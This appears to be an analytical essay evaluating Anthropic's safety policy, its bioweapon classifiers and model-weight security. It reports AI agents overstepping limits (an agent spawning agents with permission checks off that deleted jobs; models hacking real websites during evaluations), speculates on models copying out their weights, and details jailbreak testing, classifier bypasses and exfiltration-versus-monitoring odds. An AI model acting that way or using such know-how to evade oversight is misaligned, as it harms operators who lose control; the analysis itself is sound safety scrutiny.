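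By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study done entirely on computers, found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a right answer. On one long virology task, novices with and without AI did about equally well, perhaps because all of them had received the key scientific paper. AI clearly helps novices answer biology questions, but nobody has yet measured well how much of that help carries over to lab work.

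Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity", and slow trials do little to narrow it because the laboratory results came out nine months after Opus 4, when the company had already moved on to Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models have rapidly outgrown every biology test with public questions and methods, and that developers disclose too little about most of the other tests for anyone to judge them.

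Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it protected the model anyway because its policy put the burden of proof on the company. The uncertainty did damage another hope for the thresholds, that crossing one would persuade governments and rival developers to act, because Anthropic could hardly tell them that one had been crossed. The provisional protections stayed in place, and in February 2026 the company said it had been improving them ever since.

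### How hard a test was it?

The protections were operating on the day Anthropic released Opus 4 and included all four layers from its October 2024 plan. They were incomplete because the threshold covers four kinds of weapon and the classifiers initially dealt only with biological ones. Anthropic wrote that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

Anthropic also chose the launch date. If the classifiers had needed another month, it could have launched a month later without outsiders noticing the delay. An on-time launch is good evidence about lead time only if the company set the date in advance. Anthropic has not published the internal schedule that would show whether Opus 4 waited for its safeguards or whether the safeguards were rushed to meet the launch.

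Anthropic also judged its own readiness. Deloitte, SecureBio and the auditors supplied evidence, but none of them could refuse approval. The standard required Anthropic to show through testing that attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, but it didn't specify how many hours of testing were needed or set a pass mark, which left plenty of room for judgement. Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days before the launch.

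The decision was less optional than the word "precautionary" can make it sound. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force at the time, required ASL-3 protections for any model the company could not clear. Once the tests failed to clear Opus 4, releasing it under ASL-2 would have broken the policy. Anthropic was free to act before the results were in, and it did. This was sensible preparation, and it meant the company never had to choose between holding back a finished model and breaking its policy.

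## Did the commitment produce stronger safeguards against misuse?

The classifiers that guard Claude against helping with biological weapons are the best evidence that Anthropic's policy changed what the company built. Four months before Anthropic released a model under ASL-3, the researchers who developed them wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) that they did the work "as part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commitments".

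### How the classifiers work

A classifier guard is a language model trained on many labelled examples to recognise forbidden help, but a company can hardly collect thousands of real conversations about building weapons. Sharma and colleagues therefore wrote a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules blocked help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals and allowed explanations of high-school chemistry.

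They then had a model without safety training write questions and answers for each category. They translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples with known jailbreaks so the classifier would recognise the same request in many forms. They also had a model invent new attacks and added a large pool of harmless conversations. If the threat changes, staff can edit the rules and generate new training data. For the classifiers on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses into three groups: prohibited, clearly acceptable, and possibly legitimate but close to the threat.

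The first design had two classifiers. One read the user's prompt, and the other read Claude's answer as it was generated. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a set level, the system cut the answer off.

Training the second classifier is awkward because each example has one label for the whole answer, while the classifier has to act before the answer is finished. The training procedure penalises the classifier at every token for the gap between its estimate and the final label. Later in training, it gradually replaces each estimate with the highest one so far, because the system can't undo a decision to stop. Estimates of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 eventually become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7.

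### The first tests

To test a prototype, Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if an automatic grader scored it at least half as high as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. About 183 people actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417).

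None of the researchers' 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when they required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. Many of the best reports did well by exploiting the grader, for example by giving very long answers to collect more points.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product. The researchers built a second version on a smaller model, with a much longer list of permitted uses. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and it needed 23.7% more computing than Claude alone. In automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. People had struggled to break the prototype, but the evidence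 that the more practical version resisted jailbreaks came from attacks generated by software.

Anthropic tested its classifiers in a public challenge with eight chemical weapons questions. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, and four of them went on to answer all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. The last question took each of them at least three hours, even after they had answered the other seven. They also had feedback from the grader throughout, which a real attacker would not have.

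Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to relate such results to real danger. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project had ten steps, each with an independent 60% chance of a fully detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. They offered this only as an illustration, and it probably overstates the protection the classifiers provide, since someone stuck on one step can rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

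### What Anthropic planned and what it delivered

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows that some of the four layers of defence the company planned in October 2024 have fared better than others since the launch of Opus 4.

| Planned in October 2024 | In place in May 2025 | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls that vary by user | Exemptions for organisations that staff had vetted by hand | Exemptions for named individuals at large organisations |
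| Classifiers that block content in real time | Classifiers on Opus 4, for biological weapons only | Repeated changes to make them stronger and cheaper |
| Slower monitoring of past conversations | Stronger classifiers searching for jailbreaks after the event | Low priority, because Anthropic had not found it "actionable enough" |
| Quick fixes for jailbreaks | Adjustments expected to take 1 to 10 days in many cases | Fixes slower than Anthropic had hoped |

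Anthropic also began paying outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys, and it set up a permanent bug bounty, which rewards people who report ways past the classifiers. The top reward was initially $26,000. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person needed about 50 hours to develop a good universal jailbreak, so that reward worked out to $520 an hour. By February 2026 the top reward had risen to $45,000, and an average of more than 100 people a month had taken part.

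The bounty works as a safeguard as well as a test. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and use a special account, and Anthropic can train new classifiers on their attempts. The reward gives someone who has found a jailbreak a reason to report it instead of selling it. Anthropic said it would look for signs that jailbreaks were worth more on the black market than the bounty paid.

The policy required protections that made Opus 4 "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous abilities. Anthropic took this to mean identifying the most likely routes to a weapon and putting "significant obstacles" in their way. It acknowledged that people could read the standard more strictly, but argued that a stricter reading would be too burdensome for the benefit. When it made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it saw its task as ending that. That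 was a real improvement to aim for, but Anthropic itself decided how much the commitment required.

Anthropic's interpretation of the commitment left out some threats. *Activating ASL-3 protections* states that the measures did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to hide single facts that are easy to find. Anthropic expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It was less confident about someone who could get a complete plan in one sitting and carry it out alone.

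In tests just before release, Anthropic's new classifiers blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack. They also blocked every prompt or answer from an earlier trial in which people had planned a biological attack. But they let through 35.4% of the questions in one public test of hazardous knowledge. Anthropic had expected some of these to get through, because the test's designers had left out the most dangerous questions.

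In another trial, Anthropic measured how much a working jailbreak helped novices. It divided 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the last had the guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The last group did no better than the internet group, even with an extra day to make up for technical problems, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better. The groups had only eight people each and the trial tested one jailbreak, but the result suggests that getting past the classifiers can make the model much less useful to an attacker.

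### How the classifiers have held up

In May 2025 Anthropic predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. By February 2026 it had not learned of any such jailbreak, though it acknowledged that its searches of private forums might have missed some. It had found jailbreaks through the bounty and outside testers, and had fixed all but the most recent.

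In an experiment, Anthropic built a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and tested it in another hour or two. The classifier was trained on variations of older attacks and cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Anthropic has not explained why real fixes took longer, but it had warned in 2025 that putting a new classifier into production could take days.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the two governments' AI testing bodies also found ways past the company's early classifiers. One of these, a sophisticated universal jailbreak, led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of only patching it.

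*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the later design. The old output classifier judged answers without seeing the questions, which let some attacks succeed, so the researchers replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both. This was safer but needed 50% more computing. To reduce that, they added a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing. The probe needs almost no extra computing, so it can score every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to the full classifier.

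The probe also has to judge unfinished answers, and Cunningham and colleagues found a better way to train it. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for the shared paragraph. The researchers instead weighted each token in proportion to exp(*z*/τ), where *z* is the probe's smoothed score and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours the highest scores. If τ is 1 and two tokens score 2 and −2, the first gets about 98% of the weight. The harmless opening therefore has little effect on what the probe learns.

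Researchers compared four systems. They classed a jailbreak as high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
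| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost fell sharply, but it is less certain that the safeguards became stronger. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. Across the three newer systems, testers found 8 in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate. That is better evidence for reading questions and answers together, although the questions and rewards changed between tests.

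Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. But expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty results therefore show how well the classifiers resist a motivated crowd, and probably overstate how well they resist the best attackers. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it planned to make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the bounty participants combined.

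A refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic can also hide a much higher rate for biologists, since most people never ask about viruses. In the 2025 experiment with quick fixes, the classifiers blocked 21.5% of harmless graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* uses the blood pressure drug captopril, which came from research on snake venom, to explain why harmful and legitimate research are hard to tell apart. Research on a medicine can look like research on a poison, and attackers can take advantage of that.

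Exemptions are meant to solve this problem, but an attacker could exploit each one. In February 2026 one life sciences company was allowed up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. Anthropic was also willing to offer models without classifiers to any US government user with the right security clearance, on isolated government networks. It expected to grant more exemptions over time.

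People try to misuse Claude. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) listed biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company had disrupted since December 2025.

### The route that had no classifiers

The classifiers protect only the systems that run them. In February 2026 Anthropic described sending the same test prompts through its own platform and its cloud partners' platforms to check that they all blocked the same content. It had overlooked the platforms on which contractors talk to its models and rate their answers.

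The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) covers a disclosure in Anthropic's August Risk Report. The company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on platforms used by contractors from May 2025, when it first released a model with the classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often too loosely to keep out even unsophisticated attackers. The classifiers were off because of a setting meant for internal use, which disabled both the blocking and the recording of suspicious conversations.

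Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message from the contractors. It flagged 1,197 conversations, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that real harm was very unlikely, but that there were more likely to be similar gaps it didn't know about than it had previously thought. It raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

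In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi (2026) also thought the correction might point to further errors. His opinion of the company still improved slightly, because he had expected mistakes at least this bad and had not expected it to admit them all.

Sharma's team had encountered a smaller version of the problem in 2025, when one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. They traced the result to a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. In both cases, the way engineers had connected the classifier to the rest of the system mattered more than the classifier itself. Karnofsky had described this kind of coordination as the policy's main contribution, but for eleven months it did not reach a system with 50,000 users. A public commitment gives staff a reason to protect the routes they know about but does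 not help them find the ones they have missed.

### How much credit does the policy deserve?

Karnofsky claims that Anthropic needed something very like the RSP to make its protection as strong as it became, and he calls the result a partial success. Anthropic might have built some kind of biology filter anyway, as several other developers have.

Records from before the launch support him. Besides Sharma and colleagues' note, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* presented the classifiers as part of the work needed to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. Both were written while the work was under way, so they are better evidence of Anthropic's reasons than a later account.

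The classifiers' drawbacks also suggest that the policy helped keep them in place. They initially required about a fifth more computing, slowed down some legitimate scientists, and protected against an attack that most customers will never think about. A product team trying to save computing would have had good reason to weaken them, and the policy made that hard to do before a launch. Better engineering later reduced the extra computing, apparently without weakening the protection. However, Anthropic also had commercial reasons to pay for the classifiers.

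Anthropic also put the classifiers only where the policy called for them. It launched Sonnet 4 without them, and in February 2026 it still kept Claude Haiku 4.5, a major commercial model, under the baseline protections. This is consistent with the policy's threshold determining where the effort went. But a company with no policy might have made the same choice, because the weaker models were also less dangerous.

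Karnofsky doubts that the work deserved all the effort it received. He does not count novices making weapons with AI among the very worst dangers, and the later laboratory trial with novices gives his doubt some support. He sees part of the benefit as practice, since the company may one day need equally strong defences against a more serious kind of misuse.

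## Did the commitment produce stronger protection for model weights?

Anthropic's classifiers don't protect a model that someone else is running, so the ASL-3 commitment also covered theft of the weights. The policy seems to have pushed this work forward, but the quality of the resulting protection is harder to judge. Hundreds of people have attacked the classifiers, and Anthropic has published the results, whereas public information about the controls around the weights comes almost entirely from Anthropic's own descriptions. Karnofsky thinks the policy helped but may have directed too much effort at the weights themselves.

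### Who the controls were meant to stop

The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's May 2025 report listed these attackers as politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, companies spying on rivals, and employees who have no access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic is also supposed to withstand government hackers who send the same fake login page to thousands of companies, but the standard does not cover those who single out Anthropic and break in with a new combination of techniques. It also excludes roughly ten private groups with similar skill and backing.

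Anthropic said it left these attackers out because they would gain little, since a government with its own weapons scientists does not need Claude's help. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave a different reason, saying that stopping them would take more security than it had achieved.

Both reasons can be true, but the 2025 reason weakens as models become more useful to governments. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog rud.is, Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5 showed a meaningful leap in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The RSP has no threshold for that ability, so the leap alone did not require Anthropic to strengthen its protection of the weights.

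### Six routes to the weights

Anthropic considered six routes an attacker could use. Four of them give the attacker a foothold:

- infecting or stealing an employee's laptop or phone;
- tampering with software or cloud services that Anthropic depends on;
- breaking into an office, or coercing someone who works there;
- attacking servers and cloud systems that are open to the internet.

An attacker with limited access would then try to expand it to include the weights, which security specialists call privilege escalation. The last route is exfiltration, or getting the data out.

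An outside attacker normally has to break into the network, gain wider access and then move the weights out, so the company has several chances to stop the theft. If the controls at each of these three steps independently stopped 70% of attempts, about 3% of attempts would succeed. In practice, an attacker who took over an administrator's account might get past several controls at once.

Anthropic reported that it had introduced more than 100 new controls for ASL-3. It did not publish a list, and the number means little without one, because a control can be anything from a changed setting to a year of engineering work. It described four of the controls in more detail.

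Under two-party approval, an employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore cannot reach the weights with that account alone. Security staff also have fewer legitimate uses to monitor, so an unusual one is easier to notice.

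Staff devices run only programs that Anthropic has approved in advance, so a malicious program that arrives by email should not start. Anthropic claims only that the approved list and detection software together block "less sophisticated malware".

Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. Engineers sign every change cryptographically so that others can check who made it. Designated teams are responsible for the most sensitive parts of these repositories. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, which saves engineers' time but gives the model a small part in protecting its own weights.

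Weights are also stored on the systems of cloud companies that sell access to Claude. Anthropic required those companies to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people and approval for access.

### Limiting outgoing data

The fourth control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because the weights are very large files. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying out one terabyte of weights would take about 11.6 days. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", and three terabytes would take about 35 days at the same speed. Anthropic has not published its actual limit.

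The delay helps only if someone notices the transfer. If the security team had a 20% chance of spotting it each day, a thief who needed 11.6 days would have about an 8% chance of finishing unnoticed. At ten megabytes per second, the copy would take just over a day, and the thief's chance would be about 77%. A thief could also shrink the files first, for example by storing each number less precisely. Copying files a quarter of the size would take about 2.9 days at the slower speed, raising the thief's chance to about 52%.

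Anthropic cannot put one low limit on all outgoing data, because its computers send answers to customers all day. If 500,000 customers each received 100 bytes of text per second, 50 megabytes would leave every second, and a thief taking one more megabyte per second would add only 2%. Engineers therefore need to know what each outgoing connection is for before they can set a tight limit on it. Anthropic wrote that the control had itself been a "forcing function", because staff had to understand how data left the company's systems, which also helped them detect and respond to attacks.

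In May 2025, Anthropic called this control preliminary and more experimental than the others, many of which followed common practice at security-conscious companies. It expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into many of its other systems would find it very hard to copy the weights before being caught. It also saw the limits as preparation for moving the weights to networks with no outside connection, if necessary.

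The limits protect smaller secrets much less. At one megabyte per second, someone could send out a ten-megabyte file describing a valuable training method in ten seconds. The limits also do not stop someone from walking out with a disk, or from secretly altering a model without taking anything.

### The October 2024 plan and the May 2025 report

When Anthropic published its seventeen groups of planned security measures in October 2024, it did not say which were already in place. The comparison below therefore shows which ones it later reported, but not how much it built between the plan and the later reports.

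| Planned in October 2024 | Reported in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Clearance levels and permissions set by role | Permissions set by role; clearance levels not mentioned |
| Research tools without direct access to weights | Not mentioned |
| Inventory of all software in use | Not mentioned |
| Scanning of outside software for flaws | Scanning and package checks |
| Records of where software comes from | Signed software builds |
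| Only approved software on staff devices | In place |
| Automatic updates for staff devices | Device health monitoring; updates not mentioned |
| Hardware from vetted manufacturers | Restricted list of vetted vendors |
| Executive Risk Council | Not mentioned |
| Temporary, jointly approved access to weights | In place |
| Infrastructure defined in code and reviewed by security staff | Security review of infrastructure changes |
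| Standards and audits for cloud settings | Configuration standards and restricted storage |
| Simulated attacks by outside and in-house experts | Regular simulated attacks and a bug bounty |
| Central storage and analysis of security logs | In place |
| Monitoring of access to weights | In place |
| Decoys, including fake weights | Decoys |
| Searches of offices for listening devices | Layered office security; searches not mentioned |

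Ten of the seventeen controls have a clear counterpart in the May 2025 report, and four have a partial one. The other three do not appear in the report, but Anthropic said it had not described every control, so it may have put them in place too.

One of the missing items reappears in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old Roadmap goals. In February 2026, the company was considering a pilot in which all work on its models, including research and training, would go through a software interface instead of using the raw weights. This was a more ambitious version of the research tools it had planned sixteen months earlier. The pilot was one of several candidates for long-term security projects, and Anthropic chose two others.

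The biggest difference is that the October 2024 plan does not mention the limits on outgoing data, which became the centrepiece of the programme. Anthropic may have kept them secret, or it may have adopted them in the seven months before launch, which would help explain why they were still preliminary. Either way, a company could have met every item on its published list without them. Because the policy focused on outcomes, Anthropic could adopt a better measure than those it had listed.

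The May 2025 report also shows that the controls had gaps. Anthropic wrote that it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to them. An exception might let a researcher run an unapproved program. Companies normally allow some exceptions, but a thief needs only one that leads to the weights. Anthropic did not say how many there were.

### Did the policy point people at the right problem?

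Karnofsky believes that the RSP prompted a concerted effort on ASL-3 security across Anthropic. Much of that effort went into a few measures that seemed especially important or promising, above all limits on outgoing data. He thinks it was good that the policy made Anthropic build up its security capacity more aggressively. Published staffing figures don't show whether the policy had this effect. The share of employees in security work fell from about 8% in May 2024 to 5.2% in May 2025, but the security team could still have grown, only more slowly than the company.

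He is less sure about the attention to the weights. He had emphasised weight security himself and takes some responsibility for that attention, but he now has a better sense of how hard it is to protect weights from the strongest attackers. He calls the limits on outgoing data a pretty good bet but accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

His main worry is that this focus caused Anthropic to underinvest in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against almost any attacker. An incident in the August 2026 Risk Report seems to illustrate this. As rud.is recounts it, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's automated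 monitoring did not cover that employee's agents, so the company found out when the jobs disappeared. Nobody stole anything, and a limit on outgoing data would not have helped.

Karnofsky also thinks Anthropic probably meets the narrower reading of the ASL-3 standard, which leaves out sophisticated insiders, even without the limits on outgoing data. If he is right, the final version of the commitment did not require those limits, which took more effort than any other control. The push for them may have come from staff who thought they had to meet the stricter reading. The commitment changed what staff worked on, but partly because people disagreed about what it meant, and that disagreement may have drawn effort away from more ordinary work.

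### The case for putting weights first

The strongest argument for protecting the weights first is that a theft cannot be undone. In April 2026, contractors at outside vendors obtained a key that let them use Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic could revoke their access once it found out, which would not have worked against someone with a copy of the weights.

Anthropic's recent products strengthen this argument. According to rud.is, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 is for general release and has classifiers that block more kinds of request, while only invited organisations can use Mythos 5. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, with no invitation and no classifiers. The August Risk Report also describes an internal model, Model 2, which thezvi reports is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic does not plan to release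 it, so no outsider can jailbreak it, and stealing it may be the easiest way to get it.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that security at frontier AI companies does not match the abilities of their most advanced internal models. It warns that model weights and training methods could be stolen, and that a model could try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

Some features of weights also make them easier to defend than most secrets. They are large, a company can keep them in a limited number of places, and few employees need to handle them directly, so unusual access stands out. By contrast, a training method can fit in a short document or in someone's memory.

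Two objections seem serious to me. The first is that protecting weights matters less if attackers can legally download a comparable model, and the blogger at rud.is thinks GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. That is one person's opinion, but even a model somewhat behind Anthropic's best would be good enough for many attackers. The second is that ordinary security also protects the weights. An attacker who gets in through a neglected server has already passed several barriers, so Anthropic could spend too much on the last barrier and leave the earlier ones weak.

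### What has changed in 2026

Anthropic has moved some way towards Karnofsky's view. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) describes security as a matter of "the strength of the weakest link" and sets a goal of completing a strong majority of a long list of improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed part of its research on extreme security by four and a half months so that the same people could speed up this broader work. In October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of the platforms its models run on, because it is building more of its own facilities.

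The controls around the weights have changed less, at least in public. The February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable controls, including three of the four from May 2025 but not the fourth, stricter review of code changes. Anthropic now requires people with privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. It also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so that a stolen login should be useless on a thief's computer. Most of the other controls have a counterpart in the 2025 report.

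The August report also lists ten controls, but rud.is found that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. The public list in February showed a redaction on only one, the two-party approval. More redactions could mean that Anthropic found more weaknesses, or that it described them more frankly in the version for staff. Hiding such details from attackers is sensible, but without them outsiders cannot judge whether the controls got stronger or weaker between the two reports.

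Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It is adding computers from several providers whose security varies, and it thinks attackers are gaining from better models faster than defenders are. It also expects its other protections, such as those against distillation, to make theft more attractive. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers. As Anthropic makes that harder and checks its customers more carefully, stealing the weights becomes a better option by comparison.

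The commitment has also become less specific. In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic kept the aim of stopping most attackers but dropped the earlier lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid. In its Roadmap, Anthropic promises protections at least as rigorous as today's but does not guarantee that they will work as well against future attackers.

The models themselves may become a threat to the weights. Anthropic argues that it would detect a model trying to copy itself out, but thezvi doubts that it could reliably stop future models from doing so. He points to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed past evaluations after similar events at OpenAI. Internet access from a test computer is not access to the weights, so this does not show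 that a model could have stolen them. It does suggest that Anthropic had not extended to its test systems the careful mapping of outgoing data that it had counted as a benefit of its limits in 2025.

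## What happens when the safeguards are not ready by the deadline?

A company whose safeguards are late can delay the model, restrict it, admit to breaking its policy, or change the policy so that its existing safeguards are enough. Changing the policy disrupts the launch least. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and outsiders still cannot tell whether it was correcting a badly written rule or weakening a requirement it was about to miss.

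### What Anthropic had promised to do if it was late

In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing scaling or delaying new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. By May 2025 it had turned that commitment into a series of steps.

If a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Against misuse, Anthropic might block some answers, use a weaker model for a particular subject, or make its monitoring more sensitive. Against theft, it might move the weights to an isolated network used only for that purpose. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic had to replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also had to pause training on any model of equal or greater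 ability until ASL-3 security was in place. Missing the deployment standard alone did not require a pause in training.

Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely. The officer had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed material risk, but could leave minor breaches for a quarterly summary. Anthropic promised the public only periodic information about reported breaches. An outsider could therefore fail to notice that a safeguard was late, since interim and finished measures look the same from outside.

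### Eight days before the launch

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 31 March 2025. Anthropic replaced it 44 days later to change one footnote about its employees.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic would mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Whom it left out | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
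| What "sophisticated" meant | No definition | Anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights |

The new footnote classifies insiders as "sophisticated" by their access, regardless of skill, so a careless engineer who can request access counts as sophisticated, while a gifted hacker in the finance department counts as basic. An employee who can request access but has none today fits both definitions. The old wording seems to have required Anthropic to stop a resentful researcher who worked with the weights and had no ties to a foreign government, but the company no longer had to do so after 14 May.

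On its update page, Anthropic called this "a minor revision". It argued that jailbreaks matter more than theft at the weapons threshold, and added that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly change the risk. A model able to do an entry-level AI researcher's work would also have needed ASL-3 security. Anthropic said the danger there came mostly from the model sabotaging work inside the company, which does not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

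Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued in 2023 that companies should write such policies, objected the day after the release that Anthropic had not explained which systems "process model weights" or how many people could get access to them. He guessed that the phrase covered anyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which might be a large share of the technical staff.

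He also doubted that Anthropic could exclude these insiders from scope and still stop the outside attackers it had kept in scope. Criminal groups commonly break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights partly addresses this problem.

He also argues that employees can judge their company's security by asking themselves how they would steal the weights. Once the standard no longer covers theft of the weights by employees, an engineer who sees an easy way to take them can't point to a requirement that the company is failing to meet. The change therefore weakened the kind of internal complaint that Karnofsky credits with much of the policy's effect.

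Greenblatt thought Anthropic's reasons addressed too little of the danger. Thieves might steal the weights for their value, and copies could then spread to people who want weapons. A less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. ASL-3 security also had to be adequate for every model up to the next security threshold, which Anthropic had set at roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt was more sympathetic to the change for the weapons threshold alone.

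The timing also made him suspect that Anthropic had been in breach before 14 May. The security standard applied to storing a model as well as releasing it, so Anthropic needed ASL-3 security as soon as it concluded that it could not clear Opus 4. If its protections at that point had met the old standard, he saw little reason to change the standard. He then listed ways in which it might have complied anyway:

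- Anthropic may have had temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. It could also have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the standard changed.
- An extra security review, which the policy did not require, may have found a weakness late, and Anthropic may have relied on temporary measures until the change.
- Anthropic may have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after 14 May, at most eight days before the release. Greenblatt hoped this was wrong, because putting off an assessment until a rule had been loosened would be especially bad.

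Nine months later, Karnofsky (2026) explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic staff had interpreted the target in two ways. Some thought it meant that even skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, while others did not think the company was aiming for that.

His account suggests another way Anthropic may have complied. If the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the officer or the chief executive could decide what it meant, and Anthropic would clarify the text in its next update. If the officer had already adopted the looser reading, Anthropic complied throughout, and the new footnote only recorded that decision. The old wording partly supports that reading, because a promise to mitigate "most" insider risk leaves room for exceptions. However, the old footnote named only one exception, and according to Anthropic's changelog, earlier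 versions had not explicitly excluded the people it was now leaving out. If the stricter reading, which Karnofsky thought unrealistic, was the right one, Anthropic was probably not going to meet the standard in time.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic complied with its policy without knowing when it concluded that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, how the officer interpreted the policy on that date, and whether any temporary measures were in place. Anthropic has not published any of this, or the number of employees it left out. Greenblatt did not think the immediate danger was large, and he thought other developers' policies were mostly worse. He objected that the public had to take Anthropic's compliance on trust, which would matter much more with a more dangerous model.

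### The promise to define ASL-4

In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the day Opus 4 was released, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported on a different change. Anthropic had committed in 2023 "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", but when it reached ASL-3, Lovely could find no public definition of ASL-4.

A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that Anthropic had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. After he published, the company added that its current policy did define ASL-4 thresholds. An Anthropic employee publicly replied that his claim was false and named two thresholds the company had tested Opus 4 against before releasing it.

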